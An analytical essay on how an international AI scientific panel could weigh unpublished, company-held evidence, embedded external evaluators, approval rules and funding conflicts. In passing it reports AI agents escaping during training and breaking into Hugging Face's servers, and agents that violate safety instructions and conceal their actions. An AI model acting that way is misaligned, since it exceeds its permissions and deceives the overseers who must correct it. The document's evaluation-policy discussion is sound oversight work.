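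Judging a proposal for future work differs from weighing finished studies, so a model could be poor at one and good at the other. A panel could test this with little work by giving a model the studies behind an earlier report, asking how strong the evidence is for each finding, and comparing its answers with the report writers' own. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time at first. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues had kept only the judgements the researchers felt strongly about. The panel would therefore need to measure how often its own writers agree before it could fault a model for disagreeing with them.

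## Using evidence that is unpublished, unreviewed or held by companies

AI changes too quickly for reviewers to wait for journal articles, as medical reviewers usually can. During six months of peer review, the length of the longest task that AI can complete would grow 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, or 2.8-fold if it doubles every four. AI researchers therefore often publish first as preprints, which are papers that no journal has reviewed yet. Companies describe their new models in system cards, which they write themselves and publish when they release a model. The most current data, such as test scores for unreleased models, stay inside the companies.

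Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that an assessment cannot fully satisfy both the demand for scientific rigour and the demand for the latest proprietary data. Rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but an assessment limited to such research misses that data.

### What makes an unreviewed source good enough

Bengio's 2024 interim report lists signs that a source is high quality even if no journal has reviewed it. A good source makes an original contribution, deals accurately with the existing literature and discusses possible objections in good faith. Its writers describe their methods, explain why they chose them and admit the limitations. Influence among scientists is another sign of quality.

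Most of these criteria work well for preprints. But a two-week-old result has had no time to influence anyone, so the last criterion favours older findings about older models. The list also leaves out who supplied the data and who could change the text. Both matter a great deal when the source is a company or works closely with one.

It matters who supplied the evidence and who could edit the text, even when an assessment is labelled "independent". In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. METR explains all of this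 in the summary, so careful readers can allow for it, but a panel's readers would not know to do so if the panel described the work only as an "independent evaluation".

A panel could add three questions to Bengio's list: who produced the data, who could edit the text, and whether outsiders can inspect the data. Answering them would take a few minutes per source, much less time than a peer review.

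### Company questionnaires, incident reports and pooled data

The easiest way to get information from companies is to ask for it. In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima Process, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers, so a panel can compare companies' stated practices. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. But nobody checks the answers, and a company can describe its testing without giving any results.

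Laws can require companies to report incidents they would rather keep quiet. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice allows between two and 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. California gives developers 15 days. Other countries' rules are less clear. The chair of the House of Commons science committee wrote to ask the British AI minister which reporting requirements applied to incidents like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and whether they were adequate (House of Commons, 2026).

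Such reports would be fast enough for a thematic brief, but they go to national authorities in confidence, so an international panel would probably have to use summaries. California's law requires the state's emergency office to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. The legal definitions may also leave out useful cases. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some models that deceive their developers. An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone might not qualify, even though a panel looking for early signs of danger needs to know about such near misses.

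A trusted intermediary could collect confidential data from several companies and publish only the combined results. American airlines have shared flight data and safety reports in this way since 2007, through a programme that the nonprofit MITRE operates for the Federal Aviation Administration. The programme's analysts remove the airlines' identities and look for hazards that no single airline would notice.

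Anonymity is much harder to protect when only a few companies take part. If an intermediary publishes an average, each company can use its own figure to calculate the average of the others. With two companies, each learns the other's exact figure. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for health-care providers that pooled price and cost data through a third party. It required at least five contributors, none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure, and data more than three months old. AI has few leading developers, and at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months. An intermediary for AI companies that followed this rule would give up much of the advantage of having private data.

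METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closest to such an intermediary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR studied the risk of AI agents used inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. It published the results in May, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed. It reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. A panel could cite a study like this in the same way as any other published source.

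An intermediary that holds several companies' secrets also attracts attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered the incidents near misses and spent more on security. A panel of 40 part-time experts would find it hard to protect such data, so it would do better to leave the raw files with an organisation equipped to protect them.

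### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each set out arrangements for outside evaluators to work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. It also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

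OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ enough that a panel would have to check each evaluator's agreement before citing its work. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's acceleration study at Anthropic, which began two months before Anthropic's October announcement.

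| | METR's acceleration study at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Access | Internal test scores, training metrics and forecasts, about 15 interviews | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts | Models during training, testing and internal use |
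| Limits | Anthropic could decline requests | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with employees it has not pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on unreleased models stay private | Apollo can explain its conditions and limits publicly |

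In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access for evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access Transluce received is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators, since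 nobody had forced OpenAI to accept any, but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about unreleased models is the term that most damages a fast assessment. Transluce will study at least one such model, but a panel will see only its findings on released models. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, though, so OpenAI has accepted that some people outside its management may read an unredacted report. A panel could ask for one or two of its members to have the same right, on condition that they publish only whether the full report supports the public version.

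### What a reader can check in METR's November assessment

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, a week after its team finished work there. No journal could have been that fast. METR had seen detailed figures on the company's training runs, computing power and unreleased models, as well as forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

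An official in Nairobi or Jakarta can check only part of the result. METR explains how it estimated the growth in benchmark scores and how much the estimate changes under other assumptions. The official can also read about the team's conflicts of interest, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team was not unanimous. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself, so its knowledge of them comes from the company's records and staff.

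The official cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR. Bot Mutiny lists the missing categories, which include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing the evidence.

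Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off. On the same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons for withholding information from the public do not justify withholding it from a committee. An international panel has no power over any company, so it can hardly expect better treatment than Byrne's committee.

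The panel can still use METR's assessment if it attributes the judgment to METR. It could write "METR, which saw unpublished data, judges that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research", which any reader can verify. If it instead wrote "Evidence shows that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research", readers would have to accept evidence that the panel has not seen either.

### Grading one claim

The IPCC has a method for stating how confident it is in findings based on mixed evidence. IPCC authors judge how strong the evidence is, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and separately judge how far it agrees. They combine the two judgements into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Medical guideline writers use a similar system, GRADE, in which they lower their confidence if studies are biased, imprecise, inconsistent or only indirectly related to the question.

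For example, a company report, an independent experiment and a preprint are all relevant to the claim that current AI systems can double the speed of research at a leading AI company.

According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This is the most direct evidence of the speed-up because it concerns the company's own researchers doing their usual work. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. Anthropic's February risk report had relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*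 adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

In METR's independent randomised pilot study from November, people using a newer AI model finished a research task in 4.4 hours, compared with eight hours for people using an older one. The study covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

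*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a preprint by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, describes an experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden on each. With AI, the programmers took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster. The 19% figure is useless as an estimate for late 2026 because the models tested are far out of date. The gap between belief and performance is still a reason to distrust reports in which staff estimate their own speed.

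Three sources sound like more than they are here. METR produced two of them, and it depends on Anthropic for access to the evidence behind much of its other work. The evidence that AI speeds up research at all is moderately strong, since the one contrary result concerns old models. The evidence for a doubling comes from one company, whose own public estimate was lower. A panel could therefore write:

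> Current AI systems speed up research at leading AI companies (medium confidence). They may be able to double its speed, but the evidence comes mainly from one company and outsiders cannot check it (low confidence).

METR's November assessment, which attributes most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace to AI, would support the second sentence. The panel should not quietly raise its confidence to medium based on evidence its readers can't see. It could publish two grades, "low on public evidence, medium if METR's reading of the unpublished evidence is right", and let readers decide how far to trust METR.

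### Can companies shape the findings?

Critics of close cooperation argue that a panel that needs companies' data will end up with the findings that companies prefer. A company can influence a study before it redacts anything. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, but Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One METR team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and had a colleague without that conflict review the work. These facts don't prove that the findings are biased, but an evaluator with its own source of data would not have these problems.

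Using only public evidence also gives companies influence, because they decide what becomes public. According to Brinsa, for example, the private version of Anthropic's August report put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A panel with no direct or indirect access to the private data would have repeated the milder public wording.

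Public tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo gains work from this argument, but the timing supports it, since OpenAI was still training and testing the agents when they escaped.

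The better reply to the critics is to hold the evidence to a higher standard, as Ajeya Cotra of METR does in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to certify that a company is safe, so they should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then form their own views, and companies could not get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Cotra concedes that this has limits. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code.

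A panel can also treat warnings and reassurances differently. If private data suggest a danger, the panel can report it with low confidence and ask for more evidence, since a mistake here usually does little harm. If private data suggest that a system is safe, the panel should wait for evidence that outsiders can check, because the company has an interest in that result. The rule is imperfect because a warning can also benefit a company. For example, a finding that Anthropic's research is accelerating may please investors as well as worry governments.

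Companies could still slow a panel down by promising data and delivering them late. The panel can prevent this by keeping to its evidence cut-off date, writing the finding without the missing data, and publishing a list of what it requested and what each company refused. Transluce has promised to publish such a list for its work at OpenAI.

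## Who writes, who approves and who accepts the result

After the writers of an assessment decide how far to trust a company's evidence, someone has to settle the wording, and who that is can greatly affect what the assessment says. For example, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in the press release for its first brief that current training methods can lead AI agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions, and conceal their actions". Some researchers reject "knowingly" because it attributes intentions to software, and a government with large AI companies at home might prefer to delete the whole sentence.

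### One sentence under four rules

The IPCC needs the agreement of every government, the *International AI Safety Report* gives its chair the final decision, and the UN panel relies on a "broad consensus" of its members. Under another rule, which has only been proposed, experts would write the text and a council of 40 states could change it by a two-thirds vote (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*).

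| Rule | Delay | Dilution | Dissent | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every government agrees (IPCC) | One objector can hold up a sentence | High, since vaguer wording is the usual way out | Mostly disappears from the text | Formal procedure |
| Chair decides (*International AI Safety Report*) | Little | Depends on the chair | Footnote or appendix | Next update or edition |
| Scientists broadly agree (UN panel) | Little, since one member cannot block | Moderate, since contested points tend to drop out | Not shown | New version at the same web address |
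| States amend by two-thirds (proposed) | Drafts come out at once, the yearly report waits for the council | Needs 27 of 40 states | Footnotes by single states | Between draft and final version, or in the next half-yearly paper |

At the IPCC, the sentence would appear on a screen for the delegates. One delegation might ask to add "in one incident", and another might want to delete "conceal". A small group would leave the room to look for a compromise, and the authors would check that the new wording still matched their chapter. The rules let a government put a differing view on record, but delegates normally negotiate until nobody insists on a change.

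If each of *n* governments has an independent probability *q* of objecting to a sentence, the sentence passes without objection with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For the IPCC's 195 members and *q* = 2%, that is about 2%. But governments don't act independently. If they formed 20 independent blocs that each objected 2% of the time, the probability would be 67%. Much of the difficulty therefore depends on how many separate interests a subject affects, and AI affects many.

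Approval sessions take only a week or two, so the delay matters less than the content delegates remove. In Berlin in 2014, delegates could not agree on how to group countries by income, so they took the figures on each group's emissions out of the summary of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer ministers read.

Governments catch mistakes, but only in the pages they read closely. The IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts contained a claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim was in a chapter that delegates had accepted as a whole, not in the summary they had checked line by line. The IPCC disowned the claim in January 2010, almost three years after the volume came out, and in 2011 it adopted a procedure for correcting errors.

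The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* could decide the wording of the sentence in an afternoon. The UK government's rules for the first report also require the writers to say where and why experts disagree, and to present the debate objectively. The chair could keep "knowingly" but would have to mention the researchers who reject it. A member of the advisory panel who still objected could add a footnote, as Ireland's member did in 2024. The rules do not cover errors found after publication. Different rules might not have changed the sentence in this case, since Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel.

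The UN panel's rule is the hardest to describe because nobody has said how many members "broad" requires, so readers cannot tell whether 25 or 39 members supported "knowingly". Tony Oweke explains in the article for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, whereas at the IPCC and IPBES all the member states decide these together.

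In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel had still not explained how it decides what to write when its members disagree. That complaint stands, although they overstate the panel's disclaimer by quoting it as saying that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to endorse every point, so some may well do so.

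### The proposal by Morse, Trager and Lall

Morse and colleagues wrote their proposal in April 2025, while diplomats were negotiating the resolution that created the UN panel. They wanted governments to take a real part in the work without being able to veto individual sentences. Their design has a political layer and two scientific ones.

| Body | Members | Main tasks | Decides by | Meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
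| Advisory council | 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three years | Approves the experts and the yearly report | Two-thirds, if consensus fails | Three times a year |
| Expert committee | 15 to 20 experts, two-year terms | Appoints and leads the working groups, drafts the yearly report | Consensus on the yearly report, two-thirds on working group reports | Monthly |
| Four working groups | 15 to 20 experts each | Write half-yearly and ad hoc reports | Consensus | Biweekly |

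The working groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals. Each would have a chair from the expert committee and a vice-chair from an organisation with staff and experience. Morse and colleagues suggest that the vice-chair of the group on capabilities come from the British AI institute, because of its work on the *International AI Safety Report*. This choice would also make it easier to merge the two assessments if governments wanted to.

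The expert committee would exclude anyone who currently works for a government or company, or earns significant consulting fees from one. Each working group could include up to three people with such ties to industry, because they know things that outsiders don't. Separate councils for industry and civil society would comment on the draft of the yearly report, and each could add a footnote if all its members agreed.

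Every group would publish a report and, six months later, an update. It could also write an ad hoc report on an urgent topic chosen by its chair. The group would publish both kinds as preliminary drafts as soon as it approved them, and they would become final after the expert committee had considered them. The committee would build the yearly report from this material and publish it in time for the Global Dialogue.

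After the break-in at Hugging Face, the group on capabilities could have published the disputed sentence in an ad hoc draft within weeks, and governments would have seen it at the same time as everyone else. The council would vote on it only if the experts repeated it in the yearly report. A single state could then record its disagreement in a footnote, but changing the wording would take 27 votes. The biggest difference from the IPCC is that the experts' version would stay if states could not agree, whereas the IPCC drops the sentence.

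One weakness of the design is that the yearly report also needs 27 votes to pass. Fourteen states that could not change the word "knowingly" could still threaten to reject the whole report unless the experts removed it, and Morse and colleagues give no fallback for a rejected report. The council could also be a weaker barrier to politics than it looks. The bloc of 134 developing countries makes up 69% of the UN's members, so on a council that mirrored the membership it would hold about 28 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite any sentence. The bloc rarely agrees on everything, and Morse and colleagues would reserve seats by region and encourage states to elect the leading AI countries. But the bloc could plausibly vote together on a question such as who should pay for access to AI.

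Timing is a smaller problem. With three council meetings a year, a finished report could wait up to four months for a vote. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in about that time. The drafts would help, because most of the content would already be public.

The General Assembly chose a single panel of 40 members who serve as individuals, instead of the council of states or the separate expert committee. Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations article that they wanted more say in nominating the panel's experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel. Developed countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence.

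### Choosing the 40 members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates independently: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended a list of 40, and the General Assembly voted on it as a whole.

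The UN General Assembly's resolution asked for members with outstanding expertise, from a mix of disciplines, and for balance between regions and between men and women. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and no UN staff could join. The secretary-general also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The members chosen were 19 women and 21 men, according to the United Nations.

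The nationality limit gives the United States and China two members each, although their companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. A panel that chose members only for their knowledge of the most advanced systems would have more members from both countries, but most governments would find it harder to accept.

The limit on employers does less to keep the industry out. Four of the panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. Morse and colleagues would have barred all four from the expert committee but could have placed them in working groups. Excluding them completely would protect the panel's reputation, but the panel would lose some of the few people who know how companies build these systems, and it cannot replace that knowledge by testing models or demanding data from companies.

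The UN published its criteria in advance, but its account of the selection leaves out how the reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. Publishing a shortlist, or a paragraph on why each member was chosen over similar candidates, would have taken little work and weakened one of the objections that followed.

### The vote in the General Assembly

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not record a vote. The Assembly would normally have appointed them without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States asked for one, and Mexico and the developing countries' bloc both said they regretted the request.

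The American objection was mainly about who should deal with AI. The delegate, Lauren Lovelace, argued that the UN had gone well beyond its mandate and said the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. She also criticised the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Her complaint about authority is hard to reconcile with the panel's limited role, since it is not allowed even to recommend a policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the UN did not explain why it chose each member. The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc of developing countries, also said that the selection should be transparent, inclusive and based on merit, but it welcomed the list.

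Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate alleged that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, and saw this as a possible conflict of interest. States had to vote on all 40 members together, so Ukraine abstained. Separate votes on each member would have solved this problem but created a worse one, because governments could have rejected scientists whose views they disliked.

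Some supporters used the occasion to tell the panel what they wanted from it. The British delegate urged the members to agree on procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement, and to publish them. The Chinese delegate wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue". Nine months later the panel devoted its second brief to capacity-building, ahead of all the subjects on its published list. Many developing countries had asked for the same thing, so this doesn't prove Chinese influence. But the panel could have avoided the question of influence by explaining why it changed the order.

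### The secretariat and its donors

The resolution provides no new money for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The secretary-general has to support it "within existing resources", and the UN General Assembly encourages states, companies, foundations and other donors to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. Before the panel had started, a South African journalist asked Secretary-General Guterres how a UN that expected to run out of cash by July would pay for it. He expected "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", according to a transcript published under the panel's name.

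The donors named in the preliminary report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group set up by eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thanks them for money and help and says it could not have done its work without them. It does not say how much each one gave.

The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat and raises the money. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, governments had been unwilling to leave the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on the whole UN system. Staff from the ITU and UNESCO joined, so the three bodies that reviewed the candidates now also support the members they helped to choose. Oweke notes that UN bodies compete with each other for mandates and donors. The United Nations replies that the secretariat does not direct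 the scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could filter the panel's findings. No state has a formal right to do so, which answers part of their criticism.

Members must declare all financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, both as candidates and while they serve. They also have the legal status of UN "experts on mission" and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and the preliminary report contains none.

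Tucker and colleagues compare this with three other organisations. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports. At the IPCC, authors' declarations stay confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the European model and add a conflict-of-interest committee that can exclude members from particular topics. They also propose pooling the donations, so that no donor pays for a particular report, and separating the secretariat from the digital office, which has its own policy aims.

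They stress that the missing details are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. They and their publisher disclose connections of their own. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Knowledgeable critics without such connections are hard to find in a field this small, so it makes more sense to publish declarations than to exclude everyone who has something to declare.

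### The *Byline Times* investigation

On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel's first brief came out, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it has assessed.

Part of the connection to Anthropic is easy to confirm. The panel names the Omidyar Network Fund as a donor, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *The Guardian’s Funding Relationship With Liberal Group Omidyar* reports that the Omidyar Network disclosed an investment in Anthropic in April 2024. The Daily Caller is a partisan outlet, and its article misdates the network's founding by two decades, but there is little doubt about the investment because the network disclosed it itself.

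Other ties come through the members' employers. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that researches safer AI. Its first donors in 2025 included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit. These ties don't show that a donor changed a finding, and many of these donors also fund work that is critical of AI companies.

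The panel's first brief was about a serious failure at OpenAI, and one of the panel's donors had invested in OpenAI's main competitor. This connection matters even though the brief rests on published evidence that anyone can check and OpenAI confirmed the main facts. OpenAI could use it to dismiss the next brief, and the panel could reply more easily if it had published the size of the donation.

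According to Ahmed, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. This is a smaller admission than it sounds, because a conflict of interest means only that an outside interest could affect someone's judgement, and members are expected to have some, since the resolution requires them to declare them. The UN says that the disclosure rules, together with members serving as individuals, help keep the panel impartial. The UN's record of the members' first meeting in March shows that Guterres had already made the same argument to them, referring to "conflict-of-interest safeguards".

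That defence covers the panel's members but not its donors. Under the resolution, AI companies and their investors may fund the panel as long as their contributions are public. The UN could fix this quickly by publishing the amounts and conditions, and by refusing money from AI developers and their large shareholders. With only three governments and one foundation on the donor list, it may be reluctant to turn anyone away.

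### The case against official panels

Some critics think governments should not set up such panels at all, even with better rules. CEI, the free-market think tank that called an IPCC for AI a historic mistake, repeats critics' charges that the IPCC exaggerates risks, plays down uncertainty and good news, presses scientists to conform, and lets governments fill author teams with scientists who share their politics. CEI also fears that an AI panel could come to approve models before companies may sell them. It saw the agreement at Bletchley, where eight companies accepted tests under government supervision, as a first step towards this.

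The IPCC's early projections were too low for sea level and roughly right for temperature, which does not fit the charge of exaggeration well. The pressure to conform is a better objection. Ressa described the UN panel's text as the minimum its members could all accept, and readers would not know if a sceptic disagreed with even that. Publishing named dissents, as the *International AI Safety Report* and Morse and colleagues allow, would meet this objection and take almost no extra time.

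Governments can also influence who joins. Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov is a version of CEI's warning from the opposite political direction. But with no more than two members of any one nationality among the 40, a single government has limited influence. The UN panel has no power to approve models. The 21 countries that called for mandatory testing in September 2026 didn't need a panel to do so, and a government could license AI with or without a scientific report.

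*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another Washington think tank, makes a more practical argument. It grants that imperfect cooperation is better than none, but argues that international bodies that represent countries and seek consensus are badly suited to a fast-changing technology and to responding to an unexpected AI crisis. It adds that the UN cannot enforce anything, that the funding is insecure, and that the UN mixes two aims, good research on safe AI and fairer sharing of AI's benefits.

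AEI published this in October 2025, before the panel had any members, and some of it has held up. The United States did turn against the panel, and the money does come from a few voluntary donors. AEI also warned that unpaid work would be hardest for experts in poorer countries, whose institutions have less money to spare. The panel has eight African members, but appointing them does not give them time to write.

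AEI's prediction about speed has been less accurate. The panel took only 67 days to produce its brief on an unexpected incident, partly because it is less of a consensus body than AEI supposed. AEI's argument applies much better to the Global Dialogue, where all 193 member states meet for two days a year to discuss what to do. United Nations University (2025), which is part of the UN, shares some of AEI's view of traditional panels. It argued that technologies like AI need faster reporting and new mixtures of expertise, which these panels have not fully developed.

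The point about enforcement is true but irrelevant to a scientific panel, which is supposed to inform decisions, not make them. The mixed aims are a real drawback, because 40 people who have to cover both loss of control and the development goals will know less about each than two panels of 20 would. But a panel that dealt only with the most advanced systems would probably not have won 117 votes.

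### Do governments use findings more when they take part?

Oweke assumes, as do Morse and colleagues, that a government which has had a say in a report will find it more relevant, publicise it and act on it. Morse and colleagues point to the councils of states that oversee civil aviation and nuclear safety. But those councils oversee rules and standards for industries that already have regulators in every country, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether a minister will believe a scientific finding.

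There is better evidence for letting governments ask the questions. The parties to the biodiversity convention ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it did not address their questions. The countries in the Paris Agreement asked for the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, and some of them used it soon afterwards. Britain's official climate advisers drew on it when they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and the target became law in June 2019, eight months after the report came out.

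There is much less evidence that approving the wording makes a difference. Two months after delegates approved every line of the 1.5 °C report's summary, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a climate summit in Poland "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC, where it could have blocked any sentence it disliked. The bodies that set limits on radiation exposure rely on UNSCEAR's reports, although no diplomats approve them.

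The United States declined to back the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and voted against the UN panel, although the two have little in common except their subject and Bengio's involvement. Probably no approval rule short of a veto would have kept the United States in both.

None of these cases isolates the effect of government involvement, because governments take more part in subjects they already care about and would probably use those reports more anyway. Governments also pass laws for many reasons, and the report a minister quotes may not be what persuaded anyone. A survey experiment could separate some of these effects. Researchers could show officials in several countries the same finding about AI and vary only the label, telling some that governments had approved it and others that independent scientists had written it. The officials would then say how much they believed the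 finding and whether they would act on it. This would take a few months and cost far less than one approval session.

Governments will also review the UN panel at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, about four months after the panel's first comprehensive report is due. Under the resolution, the Assembly may then decide whether the panel's terms of reference continue. Although states cannot edit the report, they could change or end the panel's mandate. The members know this while they write, so they remain under some political pressure even without an approval session.

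## Combining fast and slow assessments, and matching them to decisions

When the General Assembly reviews the UN panel in late 2027, governments may also ask why they need two yearly assessments of AI. Pouget and colleagues argued for two reports in August 2024, a year before the General Assembly set up the panel, because they thought no single report could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to most governments. But the two reports they proposed differed from each other much more than the ones governments now receive.

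### A slow report and a fast one

The proposal came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. By then, Britain had published only the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and diplomats were still negotiating the Global Digital Compact.

Pouget and colleagues wanted the UN to produce the slow report. Over a cycle of several years, governments would shape its questions and work on the text with scientists, much as they do at the IPCC. The report would cover benefits as well as risks, so that countries without a leading AI company would have a reason to take part. Pouget and colleagues expected political pressure but thought the negotiation useful in itself, because the people involved also take part in other international talks and domestic policymaking. They admitted that copying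 the IPCC might be too ambitious, since similar bodies have had less influence.

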